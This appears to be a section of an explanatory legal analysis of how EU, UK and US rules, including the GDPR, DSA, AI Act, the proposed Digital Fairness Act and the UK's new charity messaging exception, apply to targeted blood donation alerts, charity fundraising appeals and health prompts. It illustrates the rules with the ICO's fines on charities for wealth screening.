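Article 21 of the GDPR lets anyone object to direct marketing at any time, including to the profiling behind it. The sender must then stop, even if the cause is good. The GDPR doesn't define direct marketing. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, counts messages that promote a charity's aims as direct marketing.

A court might decide that a public blood service's appeals aren't marketing. Erik could still object because of his particular situation, for example by explaining that he faints, but the service could continue if it had compelling grounds that outweighed his interests. His right to refuse would then be slightly weaker against those appeals than against fundraising, where it is absolute. If the sender relies on his consent, he can withdraw it.

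All of these rights take effect only if Erik uses them. Ignoring five alerts in a row doesn't count as a legal objection, so a rule that stops alerts after several go unanswered would go beyond what Article 21 requires.

### Paid advertisements and unpaid prompts

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to online platforms in general since February 2024. Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It lists repeatedly asking people to make a choice they have already made as one of the practices that guidance may cover. However, Article 25 doesn't apply where the GDPR or the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices already covers the practice, as *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) points out.

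Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act (DSA) bans platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data. The DSA counts a non-commercial message as an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it. A charity's paid appeal is therefore an advertisement, but an unpaid blood donation alert from Facebook is not. A platform can't use such profiling to target the paid appeal even if the person consents. For an unpaid prompt based on the same data, explicit consent under the GDPR may be enough.

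The DSA also regulates recommender systems, which choose or rank what people see. Platforms must explain the main criteria these systems use and let users change any settings that affect those criteria. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer an option that isn't based on profiling. A system that chooses which hospital Farah hears about would probably be a recommender system, although the definition refers to a platform's own interface and a phone notification may appear outside it. The platform could provide the option without profiling by choosing at random among hospitals near an address she typed in.

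### Bans on manipulation

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems, but only if they meet all of these conditions:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Its aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
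- The decision causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it too requires significant harm.

The late-night message to Erik about a child could meet the first three conditions, but giving blood seldom does a donor significant harm. An appeal that led someone in debt to give away their rent money would be more likely to qualify. Susser and colleagues think manipulation always does some harm, so they could condemn many prompts whose harm is well short of significant.

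The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on November 11, 2026, would cover some milder practices, but neither the Parliament nor the Council has taken a position on it. It would ban ten deceptive design practices outright, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Companies would mostly have to provide an off switch for features that encourage excessive use, such as autoplay and engagement streaks. An app that rewarded people for giving several months in a row might also need an off switch for those rewards.

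The Commission considered switching such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt businesses. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that 58% of respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design wanted these features to be opt-in.

It isn't clear how far the proposal would cover prosocial prompts. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposal governs commercial practices between businesses and consumers. Farah isn't buying anything when she gives blood, so an alert with the hospital's phone number might not be covered. But the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, so it is easier to argue that a vague alert is a commercial practice if the platform wrote it to get her to open its app.

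The proposal's article on personalised advertising covers only minors and sensitive data. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's preferred option had included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities in general. An appeal timed to a donor's guilt could fall outside that article, although the broader ban on manipulative interfaces might still apply.

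### British charities that screened donors for wealth

A good cause does not excuse breaking data protection law, and the clearest evidence comes from the UK. Between 2015 and 2017 the ICO investigated how charities used donors' data and fined 13 of them. ICO's *Charity fundraising practices* explains that some had hired companies to find their richest and most valuable donors by looking into income, property values, lifestyle and friendships. Some also traced donors by piecing together information from other sources, and some traded donors' details with other charities.

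In December 2016, the ICO fined the animal charity RSPCA £25,000 and the British Heart Foundation £18,000. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, said the law "applies irrespective of how altruistic the organisation's motives might otherwise be", according to Wired-Gov's *ICO investigation reveals how charities have been exploiting supporters*. The ICO issued eleven more fines in April 2017, totalling £138,000.

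The International Fund for Animal Welfare (IFAW) received one of the eleven fines. Civil Society's *Key findings from the ICO's investigations into 11 charities* (2017) reports that IFAW submitted 685,956 requests for wealth screening between 2012 and 2013. It also disclosed almost five million records through a data-sharing scheme between 2011 and 2015, and people who wanted to opt out had to write to the charity. The ICO found IFAW's privacy notice "unduly vague" and its use of the data incompatible with what it had told donors.

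The ICO objected to what charities did without donors' knowledge. People who don't know that a company is estimating their wealth can't object to it. A charity that explained the screening clearly and gave donors a real chance to refuse would have a much better case.

Denham said she had cut the charities' fines by 90% because of the effect on donors and supporters, according to Decision Marketing's *BHF and RSPCA were facing fines of £430,000 says ICO*. IFAW's £18,000 fine came to less than 3p per wealth-screening request, which would hardly deter a charity that expected large gifts from the people it identified.

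### The UK's new rule on emails from charities

Britain's separate rules on electronic marketing, the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations, generally require consent for marketing emails and texts, as the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) explains. An older exception, the soft opt-in, lets a business email its customers about similar products, but according to Wiggin, another law firm, it doesn't cover promoting "aims and ideals". Under this exception, a shoe shop could email a past customer without consent, but a charity couldn't email a past donor to ask for another gift.

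The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed this with effect from February 5, 2026. A charity can now send such messages without consent if it meets these conditions:

- It is a charity under the UK's legal definition.
- The only purpose of the message is to further its charitable purposes.
- It got the person's contact details when they expressed interest in those purposes, or offered or gave support.
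- It offers a simple way to refuse, both when it collects the details and in every later message.

The rule covers emails, texts and direct messages on social media, according to ICO's *Charities given new flexibility to contact supporters under data law change* (2026). It doesn't cover messages to strangers whose addresses a charity has bought. It also doesn't permit secret wealth screening, because data protection law still applies to how the charity chooses recipients.

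It also doesn't help Facebook, which isn't a charity, or NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that collects blood in England. A good cause matters here only when the right kind of organisation pursues it. That seems a reasonable way to stop companies from presenting marketing as charity, though a blood alert is equally useful to patients whoever sends it.

### American state rules

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the rules vary by state. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that companies infer with algorithms. It requires consent to collect such data unless the company needs it to provide something the person has asked for. The act also applies to nonprofits, but many other states exempt nonprofits from their general privacy laws. In those states, a charity can be exempt from rules that still apply to the platform it works with.

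Some states also restrict notifications to minors, which could affect appeals to donors aged 16 or 17. A 2024 California law bars platforms with addictive feeds from notifying minors at night or during school hours without a parent's consent, but a federal judge blocked that restriction in December 2024 on free-speech grounds. New York's narrower ban on night-time notifications about such feeds takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the regulations.

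### Three prompts under European law

The table applies the EU's rules to three prompts. The UK's data protection rules would give broadly similar answers, but the DSA doesn't apply there.

| Prompt | Probably lawful if | Probably unlawful if |
|---|---|---|
| Blood alert to Farah, who signed up | The platform uses her last donation date and distance, explains this and stops when she asks | It infers an illness or pregnancy without her explicit consent |
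| Appeal for money based on inferred wealth | The sender explains the screening beforehand and lets people object | It ranks people by wealth without telling them |
| Flu vaccination prompt based on inferred diabetes | The person explicitly agreed to the inference and nobody paid for the prompt | The platform infers diabetes from her posts without asking, or shows her a paid advertisement based on it |

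The blood alert is the easiest case, but experiments complicate it. A platform might withhold some alerts at random to measure uplift, meaning how much an alert changes what people do. The GDPR lets organisations reuse data for statistics more freely than for most other purposes, but this probably doesn't cover experiments whose results are used to decide who gets an alert, because the recitals exclude statistics that support decisions about particular people. Asking permission for experiments at sign-up is safer.

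Wealth isn't sensitive data under Article 9 of the GDPR, so a sender may be able to rely on legitimate interests. The DSA also allows paid appeals to target adults by inferred wealth if the profiling doesn't use sensitive data. The German church fundraiser that chose gifts using past donations and public map data would need more care, because its list reveals people's religion. Article 9 lets religious bodies use their members' data within their own work, but they need consent to disclose it to outsiders such as a platform.

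The flu prompt is the hardest case because it mainly helps the person who gets it. A clinic can often send the same reminder lawfully, since it already has a duty to care for the patient and holds their medical records. A platform that doesn't have the user's consent could instead prompt everyone over 65. Age isn't sensitive data, and people over 65 are at higher risk from flu, but the platform would miss younger people with diabetes.

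### Where the law and the ethical views diverge

Supporters of targeting could reasonably object to this result. If a platform can tell that someone is at high risk from flu, a private message that costs almost nothing to send might protect her. The law gives more weight to the danger that a company will use the same inference to sell her something, or will reveal it to others. It also treats paid and unpaid messages differently, which is hard to justify from the recipient's point of view, since she reads the same words either way.

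Critics of manipulation have the opposite complaint, that the rules are strictest about sensitive data even though a platform can learn how to pressure Farah from ordinary data, such as which alerts she answers. If she tends to give in when an alert names her friends, the platform can use that knowledge without revealing anything about her health or religion. A regulator could object because the GDPR requires processing to be fair, but fairness is much vaguer than a ban on using health data without consent.

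The law comes closest to the view that consent is what matters, though it allows more without consent than the strictest version of that view would. It also does little for people who never signed up. Data protection law gives Farah rights over her own data, but no comparable right to a patient whose hospital the model passes over. Under the DSA, a platform must explain how it ranks information, but the hospital can't use that explanation to demand a fairer share of donors.
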